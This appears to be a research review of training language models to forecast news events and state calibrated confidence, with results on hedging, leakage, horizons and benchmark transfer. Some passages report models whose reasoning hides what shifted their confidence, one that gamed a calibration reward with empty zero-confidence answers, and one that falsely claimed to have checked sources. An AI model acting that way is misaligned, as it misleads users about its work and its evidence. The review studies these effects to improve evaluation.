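| Main test | 0.90 | 67% |
| Al Jazeera, late 2025 | 0.87 | 64% |
| Al Jazeera, early 2026 | 0.78 | 56% |

The model's average stated confidence on a question was nearly the same with or without reasoning, and reasoning did not generally raise or lower it. On the main test, reasoning raised accuracy by only 1.9 percentage points. Of the questions the model got wrong when forced to answer without reasoning, it got 4% right after reasoning and repeated the same wrong answer on 72%.

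On two-thirds of the questions, reasoning raised the probability the model computed for its leading answer. Its stated confidence didn't rise accordingly, which was arguably correct because accuracy had barely improved. The stated confidence was probably a better guide here than the internal probabilities.

A hedge in the middle of the reasoning therefore probably doesn't introduce the doubt reflected in the forecast, at least in this model. It may still accurately describe doubt that was already there. The experiment compares averages for each question, so it doesn't show whether rollouts with more hedging end in lower numbers than other rollouts on the same question.

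### Removing and adding articles

To see whether the 8B model's reasoning reveals which evidence mattered, the researchers removed one news article at a time from its prompt. They did this for 354 questions, with three rollouts for each version of the prompt, and measured how much the average stated confidence shifted and how much the text changed. They measured the change in text by the overlap of words and characters, and compared it with the normal variation between rollouts on the unaltered prompt.

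Across 1,303 removals of an article, the change in stated confidence and the change in reasoning had a rank correlation of only 0.215. Stated confidence moved by more than 0.05 in 460 cases, and in 107 of those (23%) the reasoning changed no more than it would have by chance. In those 107 cases, a reader comparing the explanations would have seen no sign that removing the article had affected the model's confidence.

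Some of those cases may be noise. If the stated confidence on one question varied between rollouts with a standard deviation of 0.066, two averages of three rollouts would differ by more than 0.05 in about 35% of comparisons even if the article had no effect. That is the same share as 460 out of 1,303. The text measure is also crude, since replacing "likely" with "unlikely" reverses the meaning but barely changes the overlap.

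The researchers then did the reverse and inserted a misleading article, written by Claude Sonnet, into 489 prompts. The model moved its forecast and cited the false article in 81.2% of cases, mentioned the article but did not follow it in 14.7%, and moved its forecast without mentioning the article in only 2.5%. The two tests differ because the model can cite an added article but not a removed one, so the effect of a removal has to show up in the rest of the argument.

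Across all 1,792 removals and insertions, a probe's estimate moved in the same direction as the stated confidence 83.6% of the time. In the 107 removals that left the reasoning unchanged, it did so 78.5% of the time. Sarfati and colleagues describe the probe as a "lie detector", but that name is too strong. Reasoning that doesn't show the effect of a removed article is not really a lie. The probe also reads the same rollouts that produced the stated confidence, so a chance difference between rollouts could move both.

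These results apply to hedges in particular. If the model calls one report "only a rumour" and then gives 0.30, the report may still have had a large influence on that number. The direct check is to remove the report and see whether the forecast changes, using enough rollouts to average out the noise.

### What hedging words mean in a model's own usage

Models can rank hedging phrases sensibly when they read them, but using the phrases consistently seems to be harder. In *Revisiting Uncertainty Estimation and Calibration of Large Language Models* (2025), Llama 4 Maverick rated statements containing "almost certain" as more probable than those containing "unlikely".

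Liu and Cohan (2026), in *Can LLMs Use Linguistic Uncertainty Markers to Reliably Reflect Intrinsic Confidence?*, allowed for the possibility that a model uses "perhaps" consistently but differently from people. They put questions from 11 datasets to 13 models and told the models to use at most one hedging phrase per sentence when uncertain. To measure a model's confidence in a sentence, they sampled further answers to the same question and took the share that did not contradict the sentence. If two of ten further answers contradict it, for example, the confidence is 0.8. They defined the meaning of "perhaps" for each model on each dataset as the average confidence of all the sentences containing it.

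Different phrases had similar average confidence, even though confidence in individual sentences ranged from 0 to 1. The averages also varied by subject. For GPT-5, a phrase's average differed from the confidence of new sentences by 0.11 on the same dataset and by 0.26 on a different one. For Qwen3-32B, the starting point for the *Future-as-Label* model, the difference grew less, from 0.11 to 0.13.

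Most models seemed to rank phrases by confidence in a consistent order across datasets. But Liu and Cohan had counted the absence of a hedge as a phrase. When they left it out, the rank correlation fell from 0.88 to 0.27 for Qwen3-32B and from 0.86 to 0.39 for Gemini 2.5 Flash. Readers can therefore learn something from whether a sentence hedges at all, but much less from the choice between "perhaps" and "probably". The study measured confidence by agreement between repeated answers, not by a stated number, and it tested general models without forecasting training.

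The numbers a model states without special training are also an unreliable standard for judging its words. *Consistent but Miscalibrated* (2026) reviews earlier work in which models rarely hedged and reported an average confidence of 94% regardless of the quality of their explanations.

How often a model hedges in its reasoning gives some information about whether its answer is wrong. *Humans Disengage, Reasoning Models Persist* (2026) compares right and wrong answers to the same items, adjusting for length. On one set of puzzles, the reasoning behind wrong answers contained 0.44 more hedging phrases per 1,000 characters than the reasoning behind right ones. On another set of tasks, the estimated difference was in the same direction, but its margin of error included zero.

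Hesitation words such as "wait" can also be more informative in some models than in others. According to *Inherited, Not Invented* (2026), models pick up these words from earlier stages of training, and how informative they are depends on the training method and the point in training. Models trained on another model's written reasoning use them far more often than models that go straight to reinforcement learning. The Polymarket study started from a model trained on another model's reasoning, so a "wait" in its forecasts may only be left over from that earlier training.

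### Counting hedges before and after training

No published study seems to have counted hedges in the same model before and after forecasting training. The closest count is by Wang and colleagues, in mathematics. They searched the reasoning of three versions of a 7-billion-parameter model for hedges such as "perhaps", self-corrections such as "wait", and admissions of ignorance such as "I don't know". The versions were the original, one trained with GRPO and rewarded only for correct answers, and one also rewarded when a probe gave higher confidence to the more promising stages of the reasoning.

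Training on correct answers alone sharply reduced self-correction. The version with the additional reward kept self-correction near its original rate and was the best calibrated, yet it hedged less than either of the others. A model can therefore be better calibrated without writing more cautiously. But the reward and the calibration figures for that version came from a probe, not from a number the model stated, so the result may not carry over to forecasting.

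Scoring the number could also change the words. Suppose half the rollouts on a question say "it is hard to say" and forecast 0.30, while the other half omit the phrase and forecast 0.10. If the true probability is 0.10, the expected rewards are −0.13 and −0.09, so rollouts with the phrase have an average advantage of −0.02 and the phrase becomes rarer. If the true probability is 0.30, the expected rewards are −0.21 and −0.25, and the phrase becomes more common. Most news questions resolve No and untrained models tend to forecast too high, so training might remove hedges simply because they accompany higher numbers, even where the evidence is thin.

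A before-and-after test would be fairly easy to run, because OpenForecaster8B, the *Future-as-Label* model and the models they started from are all public. A researcher could sample, say, ten rollouts from each on the same questions with the same articles. A researcher could also make a first count without running any model, using the rollout records from Afifi and colleagues and the test data from the Polymarket study, which include the models' reasoning.

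A word list for counting hedges in mathematics can't be reused unchanged for forecasts. A model can write "a ceasefire is unlikely" with complete confidence, because the phrase states a low probability, whereas "the reports conflict" expresses doubt about the evidence. Only the second kind of phrase is a reason to distrust the number, so the researcher should count the two kinds separately and hide the final number from the person or model sorting them.

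Phrases that describe the event can be compared with the stated number once each phrase has a numerical meaning. *Teaching Language Models to Faithfully Express their Uncertainty* (2025) uses the average number that people give to each of 35 expressions, from "impossible" to "definite". *Retrieval-Augmented Linguistic Calibration* (2026) instead gives each phrase a range of numbers, which suits loose expressions better, although a group of language models supplied the ranges. If the stated numbers improve after training while the phrases keep their old meanings, the gap between the two will grow. The comparison will be of little use near 0% and 100%, because "almost zero" fits both 2% and 0.1%.

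Training may also affect hedging by changing how long explanations are. *Measuring Judgment Quality in Natural-Language Explanations* (2026) reports that human tournament forecasters randomly assigned to probability training wrote 42.5 words per explanation, compared with 29.0 for those without it. The trained forecasters also used more statistical reasoning, even after adjustment for length. Their training taught that kind of reasoning directly, whereas a scoring rule rewards only the number. Afifi and colleagues' model made fewer search attempts as training progressed, falling from 3.8 to 2.25 per rollout. It may therefore have had less evidence to discuss and fewer occasions to hedge.

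To test whether scoring the number changes the words, the researcher could train one copy normally and another with the gradient mask from the football study, which excludes the reasoning from the update. If hedging dropped only in the first copy, that would suggest the reward was acting on the reasoning. Deleting or inserting a hedge partway through a rollout and letting the model finish would show whether the hedge affects the number that follows.

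## How dates and horizons enter the stated confidence

Some of the uncertainty in a forecast should come from the forecast date and the horizon, which is the time left until the deadline. A model forecasting the ceasefire as of December 3, 2025 has to treat that date as the present, even though its original training data end earlier, and can use only news published before then. It also has to account for the 88 days left until March 1. The same ten news summaries would justify a lower probability if the deadline were January 1.

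The prompt leaves out later news, so the model doesn't have to learn to ignore it. The model must still identify the current date and adjust for the horizon without help.

### What the horizon should do to the number

Suppose an event has a steady 10% chance of happening in any 30-day period. The chance that it doesn't happen within 90 days is 0.9 × 0.9 × 0.9 = 0.729, so the chance that it does is about 27%.

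| Days until the deadline | 30 | 60 | 90 | 180 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Probability of Yes | 10% | 19% | 27% | 47% |

Statisticians call this underlying rate the hazard. If half of a model's training questions had 30-day deadlines and half had 90-day deadlines, the model could do fairly well without learning the hazard, by answering every question with the average, about 19%. Its ECE on a pooled test would be close to zero, although its forecasts would be almost 9 points too high at 30 days and almost 9 points too low at 90. The mistake would add only 0.007 to its Brier score, a difference that would be barely distinguishable from chance on a test of 300 such questions.

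GRPO doesn't directly teach a model to adjust its confidence to the deadline. All rollouts in a group answer the same question, so they share a deadline, and training never compares a 30-day forecast with a 90-day one. The model has to learn the adjustment across many questions. In *Future-as-Label*, Turtel and colleagues mixed horizons from days to several weeks in each batch of 32 questions, so a single update could reflect both short and long deadlines.

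Questions that ask whether something will happen "by this date" mostly resolve No, because No is the default and a Yes requires the event to happen in time and meet every condition, such as a written ceasefire agreement signed by both governments. If an event has a 10% chance of happening in each 30-day period, Yes is more likely than No only when the deadline is more than 197 days away. Horizons in the ceasefire study ran from 7 to 90 days, which is probably one reason so many of its training questions resolved No.

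A longer horizon doesn't always raise the probability. Another sample question from Turtel and colleagues is whether André Ventura will win the Portuguese presidential runoff on February 8, 2026. Extra weeks before the vote don't give him extra chances to win, so an earlier forecast should usually just be less extreme. A third is whether India and Russia will announce a new payment system by January 15, 2026. The forecast date is 42 days before that deadline, but the answer depends on a statement from a summit on December 4 and 5, so most of those days hardly matter.

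Questions about whether a statistic will pass a threshold follow another pattern. If inflation is one percentage point below the threshold and its monthly changes are independent, with a standard deviation of half a percentage point, its chance of being above the threshold is about 2% after one month and 16% after four. A model therefore has to identify the kind of event before it can adjust its forecast for the horizon.

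### What the prompt contributes

The prompt in the ceasefire study tells the model that the question's date may fall after its knowledge cutoff, and that it should rely on the supplied news for the state of the world at that time. If the news is missing or insufficient, the prompt tells the model not to invent facts, but to use only durable background knowledge, acknowledge the limitation and widen its uncertainty. Some of the hedging in its answers may therefore result from these instructions.

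Turtel and colleagues gave the untrained and trained models the same prompt, so the prompt alone can't explain why calibration improved after training. But every model received these instructions, so the results don't show how much hedging the instructions produced. Measuring that would require testing both models with and without the request to widen uncertainty, and none of the results discussed here includes that comparison. If the trained model still hedged on thin evidence without being told to, it would have learned to do so.

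The instruction may even make forecasts worse on questions with deadlines. A model could respond to "widen uncertainty" by moving its forecast towards 50%, but if an event has a 10% chance per month and there is little news about it, the best 30-day forecast is still about 10%. Saying 30% instead adds 0.04 to the expected Brier loss. This could partly explain why the untrained model's forecasts seem to have been too high on average.

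Chandak and colleagues gave OpenForecaster8B less help with dates. In the prompt, they told the model that the question might be from the past, asked it to reason about uncertainty and explained the scoring rule. One sample question is which country in the Americas will report the most chikungunya cases by July 15, 2025. The prompt includes this deadline but no forecast date. The latest of its five articles is from March 24, which suggests a horizon of 113 days, but the search allowed articles up to a month before the deadline. The prompt doesn't show whether April, May and June are still in the future or have passed without any relevant events.

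The starting model, Qwen3-8B, was also unsure where its knowledge ended. When asked for its cutoff date, it most often answered October 2023 or June 2024, and it usually treated questions about 2024 as questions about the future. Forecasting practice doesn't necessarily correct this confusion. In one example, a partly trained version correctly predicted, with a confidence of 0.7, that Marco Rubio would give Harvard a week to produce records. Its explanation described him as Secretary of State in 2024, but he took office in January 2025. A reward based only on the answer and the probability would reinforce this dating error along with the correct answer.

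In another of their examples, the stated confidence changes while the prompt stays the same. The question was which country would face a new 25% US tariff by July 30, 2025, and the answer was India. Before training, the model chose South Korea with a confidence of 0.85, although its response mentioned having no news from after May 25. A version saved partway through training gave the same country 0.60 and mentioned possible new developments before the deadline. A later version leaned towards China with a confidence of 0.30. The caveat about the date of the evidence was therefore present before training, but the stated confidence didn't reflect it until later. Chandak and colleagues chose this case to illustrate hedging, so it doesn't show how common the change was.

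### Results by horizon

The main results of *Future-as-Label* and the ceasefire study pool all horizons, so a model that ignored the deadline could still look well calibrated in them. Chandak and colleagues report results by month. Accuracy and Brier scores gradually got worse from May to August 2025, and OpenForecaster8B did better than the untrained model throughout. The August questions were further than the May ones from the end of the model's training data, but they did not have longer horizons, because the search for each question could return articles up to a month before its own deadline.

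The closest evidence comes from *AlphaBet*. Ye and colleagues trained one version of their model on several forecast dates per event, 3,965 event-date pairs in total. They trained another on the same 1,028 events with one date each, spread evenly over early, middle and late stages. Training on several dates improved the Brier score (on a 0-to-2 scale) at every horizon, and most at the longest ones.

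| Time until the event resolved | Improvement over training on one date |
|---|---|
| More than 14 days | 0.072 |
| 7 to 14 days | 0.051 |
| 3 to 7 days | 0.035 |
| Less than 3 days | 0.017 |

Both versions were trained on forecasts from all stages, so the difference isn't simply due to one of them lacking long-horizon examples. But the version with several dates had nearly four times as many different situations to learn from. Early forecasts probably also had more room for improvement, since less of the evidence was available. The Brier score combines calibration with discrimination, so these figures don't show whether the model became less confident about more distant events.

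The reward also scored each date separately, so it did not directly encourage sensible changes from one forecast to the next. Ye and colleagues tried giving the model a notebook of its earlier beliefs, but it scored slightly worse with the notebook (0.630) than without it (0.626). They suggest that the reward gave no credit for notes that helped later forecasts.

None of these results shows whether training changes how often a model writes phrases such as "as of December 3" or "by March 1", or whether those phrases affect the probability it states. A simple test, with no need to wait for outcomes, would be to ask OpenForecaster8B and Qwen3-8B the same questions with deadlines 30, 60 and 90 days away. If OpenForecaster8B gave the same probability for all three deadlines on events that could happen at any time, its stated confidence would not depend on the horizon.

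### Consistency of forecasts to 2028

Chandak and colleagues did test the consistency of forecasts with much longer horizons. They used 3,000 groups of logically related questions from *Consistency Checks for Language Model Forecasters*, built from 900 generated questions that resolve by or in 2028. The outcomes are still unknown, but the forecasts can still be checked for contradictions. For example, any ceasefire before February 1 is also a ceasefire before March 1, so the earlier deadline can't have the higher probability. The paper calls this rule Consequence.

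Suppose a model breaks the rule by giving 0.30 for February 1 and 0.20 for March 1. The arbitrage measure is the largest profit a trader could guarantee by betting against these forecasts if they were market prices. Moving a price from p₀ to p₁ earns the trader log(p₁/p₀) if the event happens and log((1 − p₁)/(1 − p₀)) if it doesn't. The trader guarantees the most by moving both prices to 0.2466. The profit is then about 0.013 if the ceasefire comes before February 1 or doesn't come by March 1, and 0.28 if it comes between the two dates. The guaranteed profit is the smaller figure, 0.013, which is just above the paper's 0.01 threshold for a failed check.

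The frequentist measure is based on a hypothetical forecaster that simulates the future many times and reports how often each event happens. Chance alone would make its forecasts slightly inconsistent. The measure is the number of standard deviations by which the real forecasts differ from what this forecaster would report, scaled so that the number of simulations doesn't matter. Lower scores are better on both measures.

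| Check | Arbitrage, before | Arbitrage, after | Frequentist, before | Frequentist, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Consequence | 0.010 | 0.003 | 0.048 | 0.029 |
| Negation | 0.043 | 0.063 | 0.198 | 0.271 |
| Average of all ten checks | 0.031 | 0.026 | 0.172 | 0.165 |

The averages support the smaller gains mentioned earlier, 15% and 4%, not the 44% and 19% in the text of the OpenForecaster paper.

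The improvement on Consequence, 67% on one measure and 39% on the other, is the most relevant to deadlines. But the published averages don't separate pairs of deadlines from other kinds of implication. A model can also satisfy the Consequence check by giving the same probability for 30 and 90 days, and always answering 50% would pass seven of the ten checks. Consistency is only a rough guide to accuracy. Among the models in the original paper, the correlation between arbitrage violations of Consequence and the Brier score was 0.51 on questions from forecasting platforms and 0.21 on questions generated from news.

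### How leaks and repeated passes teach false certainty

A proper scoring rule rewards the forecast that best reflects all the information available to the model, including any that leaked from after the forecast date. Suppose a set of training prompts contains headlines such as "Deal agreed". In half of them, the headline comes from a report published after the forecast date and is always correct. In the other half, it comes from an optimistic earlier report and proves correct 60% of the time. If the model can't distinguish the two kinds, its best forecast during training is 0.80. In real use, every headline predates the forecast, so such events happen 60% of the time and a forecast of 0.80 is overconfident.

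In the experiment by Chandak and colleagues, training on unfiltered questions produced a worse forecaster, apparently because of leaked answers. When they removed only the leaks, training on the same number of questions improved the model. Training on a third as many questions with all their filters applied gave even better results. They measured accuracy and Brier score, so the comparison doesn't show how much of the damage was overconfidence.

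Their filters did not catch every leak. News outlets sometimes report an event late, so an article from a month before a question's stated resolution date may already contain the answer. When the researchers had another model search for the true resolution dates of their initial test questions, only about 70% were within a month of the stated dates. They used this search to screen the test set but, because of the cost, did not correct the training set in the same way.

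The choice of questions can leak outcomes too. A question about whether something will happen before the end of the year can resolve early only as Yes. If a researcher collects resolved questions in March, every question of this type in the collection will have resolved Yes, because the others are still open. If an event has a 10% chance of happening in each 30-day period, its probability over 360 days is 72%, but 100% of the collected questions would have resolved Yes. In the Polymarket study, Turtel and colleagues avoided this problem in their test set by keeping only questions whose scheduled closing date had passed. They don't describe the same restriction for the training set, so the model may have learned to expect Yes too often on such questions.

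Training on the same questions repeatedly causes a similar problem, even without a leak in the text. Once a model has learned that a question resolved Yes, its best forecast for that question is 1, however uncertain the event was beforehand. It may then give extreme forecasts on new questions too. Turtel and colleagues avoided this by training in a single chronological pass, which also kept the model from training on later news and then forecasting an earlier event.

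Chandak and colleagues found no notable difference between training on questions in chronological order and in shuffled order, which suggests that order matters little for their kind of question. They don't report a comparison between their five passes over the data and a single pass, so the repetition may still have done harm. A researcher could check by tracking confidence and accuracy on new questions after each pass. If confidence kept rising while accuracy stayed the same, the repetition would be making the model overconfident.

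## Whether the effect carries over to questions that are not forecasts

People mostly ask language models about things that are already settled, such as who won an award or how a chemical reaction works. A model can still be unsure of the answers and state its confidence in them. If training on forecasts taught it to judge its own uncertainty in general, its confidence should become more accurate on these questions too. But if it only learned how often it is right about the news, that may be a poor guide to how often it is right on other questions.

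### OpenForecaster on facts and science

Chandak and colleagues tested OpenForecaster8B on three benchmarks, with no news articles in the prompt. SimpleQA tests recall of short, often obscure facts. GPQA-Diamond has multiple-choice questions written by experts in biology, physics and chemistry, and MMLU-Pro has multiple-choice questions from many academic subjects. They report better calibration across the three than Qwen3-8B had before forecasting training, and they chart the gains in relative terms. Relative gains can be hard to interpret, since a fall in ECE from 0.60 to 0.30 and one from 0.04 to 0.02 are both 50% improvements.

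The benchmarks were more like the model's training than they may seem. The researchers randomly included between zero and five article excerpts in each training prompt, so the model had already practised answering without any. SimpleQA also uses the same short-answer format as nearly all the training questions. The researchers acknowledge that some training questions may concern events from before the model's knowledge cutoff, so it may have recalled those answers rather than forecast them.

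Chandak and colleagues suggest using the improved calibration to reduce hallucinations, which are false answers that a model presents as fact. A simple program would replace an answer with "I do not know" whenever the model states a probability below 0.1. Suppose a model answers 1,000 SimpleQA questions, gets 120 right, and states a probability below 0.1 for 600 of its answers. If 570 of those 600 are wrong and 30 are right, the program would leave 400 answers, of which 90 are right. The share of right answers would rise from 12% to 22.5%.

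This works only if the model gives low confidence to the answers most likely to be wrong. A model that stated 0.12 for every answer would be perfectly calibrated on this test, but the rule would remove none of them. The rule would also remove few answers on GPQA-Diamond, where a blind guess among four options is right a quarter of the time and a calibrated model should rarely state a confidence below 0.1.

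In an earlier NeurIPS conference abstract, Chandak and colleagues wrote that the training itself reduced hallucinations on SimpleQA. In the full paper and their LessWrong summary, *OpenForecaster*, they claim only that better calibration can be used to reduce hallucinations. The full paper doesn't report how many right and wrong answers the rule would withhold.

### How lower numbers can pass for better calibration

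Suppose a model states 90% confidence in every answer, and is right 30% of the time on a hard test and 90% of the time on an easy one. Training then lowers its stated confidence to 50% on every answer and changes nothing else.

| | Hard test, 30% right | Easy test, 90% right |
|---|---|---|
| ECE at 0.9 | 0.6 | 0 |
| ECE at 0.5 | 0.2 | 0.4 |
| Brier score at 0.9 | 0.57 | 0.09 |
| Brier score at 0.5 | 0.25 | 0.25 |

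The model's calibration improved on the hard test but worsened by the same amount on the easy one, so someone who ran only the hard test would conclude that the model had become much better calibrated. AUROC is 0.5 in all four cases, as it is for any constant forecast.

Adding more tests doesn't necessarily help researchers detect a uniform drop in confidence. If training lowered every stated confidence from 0.9 to 0.6, ECE would also improve on a third test where the model was right 70% of the time, from 0.2 to 0.1. Lowering confidence a little helps on any test where the model was overconfident. To detect a uniform drop, researchers need a test where the model was already well calibrated or underconfident before the training. GSM8K, a set of school arithmetic problems, and CommonsenseQA, which covers everyday knowledge, are good candidates because even small models answer most of their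 questions correctly.

The three benchmarks used for OpenForecaster are all difficult by design, so calibration on them could improve either because the model learned to judge its answers or because it learned to state lower numbers. AUROC would help distinguish these explanations, since uniformly lowering confidence doesn't change it. Chandak and colleagues report calibration and accuracy but not AUROC, and they include no easy benchmark.

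### The same kind of reward without forecasts

*Beyond Binary Rewards* reports the missing figures for a similar reward, though its training questions were not forecasts. Damani and colleagues used the adapted Brier score, which gives a point for a correct answer and subtracts a penalty for misstated confidence. Chandak and colleagues tried the same reward before adding their extra point for accuracy.

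Damani and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-7B on 20,000 questions from HotpotQA, each of which needs facts from two paragraphs. They removed both paragraphs from a third of the prompts and one paragraph from another third, so the prompts often lacked enough evidence to settle the answer. They trained a second copy with a reward for correct answers only. Both runs omitted the division by the standard deviation. The table gives the results on HotpotQA and the averages over six other tests.

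| | Accuracy | ECE | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|
| HotpotQA: untrained | 39.7% | 0.53 | 0.54 |
| Rewarded for correct answers only | 63.0% | 0.37 | 0.50 |
| Rewarded for confidence too | 62.1% | 0.03 | 0.69 |
| Six other tests: untrained | 53.3% | 0.40 | 0.54 |
| Rewarded for correct answers only | 53.9% | 0.46 | 0.50 |
| Rewarded for confidence too | 56.2% | 0.21 | 0.68 |

Scoring the model's stated confidence barely reduced accuracy and halved the calibration error on unfamiliar tests, whereas rewarding only correct answers increased that error. Almost all of the improvement in AUROC carried over to these tests. But the separate results for the six tests, listed here from hardest to easiest, show that calibration did not improve on every test.

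| Test | Accuracy after training | ECE before | ECE after | AUROC before | AUROC after |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SimpleQA | 12.1% | 0.81 | 0.34 | 0.50 | 0.60 |
| GPQA | 41.5% | 0.51 | 0.16 | 0.49 | 0.55 |
| MATH-500 | 45.4% | 0.49 | 0.19 | 0.59 | 0.72 |
| TriviaQA | 60.8% | 0.37 | 0.06 | 0.51 | 0.73 |
| GSM8K | 86.3% | 0.22 | 0.20 | 0.52 | 0.74 |
| CommonsenseQA | 91.3% | 0.00 | 0.30 | 0.62 | 0.73 |

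Expected calibration error fell steeply on the four harder tests, hardly changed on GSM8K and rose from 0.00 to 0.30 on CommonsenseQA. The model was right on 91% of CommonsenseQA questions, so it can't have been overconfident by 30 points on average and must have become underconfident. If nearly all the calibration errors on each test were in one direction, its average stated confidence was about 61% on CommonsenseQA and 46% on SimpleQA, a difference of about 15 points between two tests on which its accuracy differed by 79.

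The real results therefore look much like the invented example. If the trained model had given the same answers but stated 50% confidence in each, its average ECE over the six tests would have been 0.23, close to the actual 0.21, and its Brier score would have been 0.25. Training lowered the Brier score from 0.41 to 0.21, so always stating 50% would have achieved about four-fifths of the improvement.

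The remaining fifth is still useful, because AUROC rose on all six tests, and the 95% intervals before and after training overlap only on GPQA and CommonsenseQA. After training, the model also used the whole range of confidence, while the copy rewarded only for correct answers gave nearly all its answers a confidence between 0.9 and 1. The model had learned to some extent which of its answers were more likely to be wrong, even though its overall confidence matched its accuracy much better on some tests than on others.

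Damani and colleagues repeated the experiment with 15,000 mathematics problems. The average ECE on five tests from other subjects fell from 0.45 to 0.25, but AUROC rose only from 0.53 to 0.60. On CommonsenseQA and SimpleQA, the training did little except lower the model's stated confidence. ECE rose from 0.00 to 0.34 on CommonsenseQA, while AUROC stayed at 0.62. On SimpleQA, ECE fell from 0.81 to 0.54, while AUROC went from 0.50 to 0.52.

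SimpleQA is particularly easy to misread in this way because small models get so few of its questions right. The researchers also trained a separate classifier to estimate whether answers from the HotpotQA model rewarded only for correctness were right. Its ECE was 0.06 on SimpleQA, the lowest of any method, but 0.63 on GSM8K, where 80% of the answers were right. The classifier had apparently given low probabilities to the answers on both datasets.

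### Whether forecasting matters or only the scoring

In one of its smaller experiments, *Beyond Binary Rewards* trained Qwen3-8B, OpenForecaster8B's starting model, on HotpotQA. On the other tests, the model's average ECE and Brier score both fell from 0.28 to 0.17, and its AUROC rose from 0.59 to 0.71. It was right 65.6% of the time, so stating the same confidence for every answer would have given a Brier score of about 0.23 at best. Lowering confidence uniformly could therefore account for only about half of the Brier improvement. A copy trained for correct answers alone was as accurate but no better calibrated than the original model.

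So a Qwen3-8B model can become better calibrated on unfamiliar questions without being trained on forecasting questions. OpenForecaster's results on the three benchmarks may therefore come from scoring the stated confidence, which both studies did, and not from forecasting in particular.

Forecasting could still matter because the outcome of a real event is often uncertain even to someone who has read everything, so a model that practises on such events can't succeed by becoming more certain of everything. But a forecast calls for a different judgment from a question of fact. A model forecasting a ceasefire has to judge how far the news determines what will happen, while a model naming the winner of an old award has to judge how reliable its memory is, so skill at the first task may not carry over to the second. In the biology experiments by Igoe and colleagues, calibration carried over to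 a new area but discrimination did not, and those areas were much more alike than news and chemistry.

Applying the scoring to ordinary questions also has a risk that yes/no forecasts lack. When Damani and colleagues took a model already trained for accuracy and rewarded only its calibration, it began to give empty or trivial answers with a confidence of 0, which made it perfectly calibrated but never correct. The model can't do this on a yes/no question about a ceasefire, because it can't choose an outcome that is sure to be wrong.

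The log score can cause the same problem even when a correct answer earns a point, because its penalty for uncertainty can exceed that point. In a toy task, the model guessed which of five options would be drawn next after seeing at most five earlier draws. With the log score, it learned to give an invalid answer with zero confidence nearly every time, while with the Brier score it kept guessing and was right 34.4% of the time. On HotpotQA, the log score did not cause this problem, and the model was only slightly less accurate and less well calibrated than with the Brier score.

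### Supervised training on random numbers

Baldelli, Kuriakose and colleagues (2026), in *Probabilistic Calibration Is a Trainable Capability in Language Models*, tested whether a skill with probabilities spreads from one task to others. They trained 12 models with 0.6 to 27 billion parameters to produce random numbers from a named distribution. A calibrated model in their sense would, for example, answer heads half the time when asked for a fair coin toss. They distinguish this from a model's confidence in its own knowledge, so their results don't show whether stated confidence improves.

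The experiment used ordinary supervised training instead of reinforcement learning. One version gave the model the correct probability of each possible next token, and the other gave it numbers drawn at random from the requested distribution. The model was trained on 24 families of distributions and tested on 12 others. On the new families, the typical gap between the numbers it produced and the requested distribution shrank by a factor of two to four.

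The gains carried over to some tasks in ordinary language but not others. The researchers asked each model 100 times for something random, such as a city or an animal. With the first kind of training, the share of distinct answers rose from 10.9% to 49.1% for Qwen3-14B but fell from 36.4% to 18.8% for the 3-billion-parameter Llama 3.2. Eight of the 12 models gave more varied answers after either kind of training. The researchers also asked the models to write medical multiple-choice questions with the correct answer equally often in each position. Most came closer to an even spread, but after the first kind of training, seven models wrote fewer questions in a usable form.

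Some models also lost other abilities. Arithmetic, tested on a short version of GSM8K, declined most clearly. The combined score on five general tests fell for most models, although a few medium and large ones improved. Baldelli and colleagues suggest that the models became less likely to reason at length because they had been trained to give a number without any reasoning.

Training may do less harm if the model still reasons before it answers. In *Beyond Binary Rewards*, the models did so, and training on HotpotQA raised accuracy on GSM8K from 73.5% to 86.3%. But narrow training did some harm there too. One version of the mathematics model first learned from 500 written examples of how to examine its own solutions. After reinforcement learning, its accuracy on other subjects was 43.8%, below the untrained model's 47.8%. It often found the right answer in its reasoning and then put an unrelated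 number in the answer field. Instructing it not to do this raised accuracy to 49.8%.

### A controlled comparison

Comparing OpenForecaster with the Qwen3-8B model trained on HotpotQA doesn't show what forecasting adds, because too much else differed. Chandak and colleagues gave the extra point for accuracy and used about 2.2 million rollouts, while the main HotpotQA run used 640,000. Both groups tested on SimpleQA and versions of GPQA, but their other tests differed.

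A fair experiment would train two copies of one model with the same reward and number of rollouts, one on forecasts and the other on settled facts. A researcher could use the same method to write both sets of questions from news articles. The forecasting copy would get questions from recent news, such as who will become prime minister of Ukraine. The other copy would have to recall the answers to questions from news published years before the model's training data end, such as who became prime minister in an earlier year.

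The untrained model should get the same share of the forecasting and factual training questions right. OpenForecaster8B was right on 33% of its test questions. If the copy trained on facts were right 70% of the time during training, it would learn to state higher confidence, and the forecasting copy would then look better calibrated on any hard test simply because it stated lower confidence.

Both copies should then be tested on new forecasting questions, hard factual tests such as SimpleQA and easy ones such as CommonsenseQA, with accuracy, average confidence, ECE and AUROC reported for each. If both improved equally on the factual tests, the scoring would be enough to explain OpenForecaster's result. If the forecasting copy had the higher AUROC on the factual tests, forecasting would have taught it something about its own knowledge that practice on facts did not.

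Without training another model, a researcher could fit a simple correction to the untrained Qwen3-8B's past forecasts and apply it to the confidence the model states in its answers on SimpleQA, GPQA-Diamond and MMLU-Pro. If the corrected confidence were as well calibrated as OpenForecaster8B's, a general shift in stated confidence would explain the gain in calibration.

### Hedging in ordinary answers

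People rarely ask for a probability in conversation, so any benefit would have to show in the model's words. *Beyond Binary Rewards* gives an example of how the wording can change. The question was who received the Oceanography Society's Jerlov Award in 2018, and the answer is Annick Bricaud. The untrained model named someone else with 95% confidence, and the copy trained only for correct answers named another wrong person with 100% confidence. The copy trained on confidence was also wrong, but it stated 25% confidence and noted that the person it had named was not well known in the field.

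That is a useful warning to a reader, but the answer would still be shown under the rule that withholds anything below 0.1. Part of the hedging was also false, because the model wrote that the society's website and other reliable sources did not name the winner when it had not consulted any.

Damani and colleagues also prompted the model to hedge, instructing it to discuss its uncertainty before stating a number and rewarding it for following that format. When they told the trained model to skip the discussion, its average expected calibration error (ECE) on the six other tests rose from 0.21 to 0.26. When they asked a copy trained only for correct answers to include the discussion, its ECE fell from 0.46 to 0.39. Discussing uncertainty therefore reduced the error somewhat, but scoring the model's confidence during training reduced it much more.

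The researchers also tested whether the written doubts were informative without the confidence number. They removed the stated confidence from the responses and trained classifiers to predict from the remaining text whether each answer was right. Small classifiers, with 0.5 and 1.5 billion parameters, did better with these responses than with those of the copy trained only for correct answers, which didn't discuss uncertainty. A classifier with 7 billion parameters did about equally well with either, perhaps because it could detect weak points in an argument without the written doubts. Readers who don't know the subject may be more like the small classifiers, and so benefit more from the doubts.

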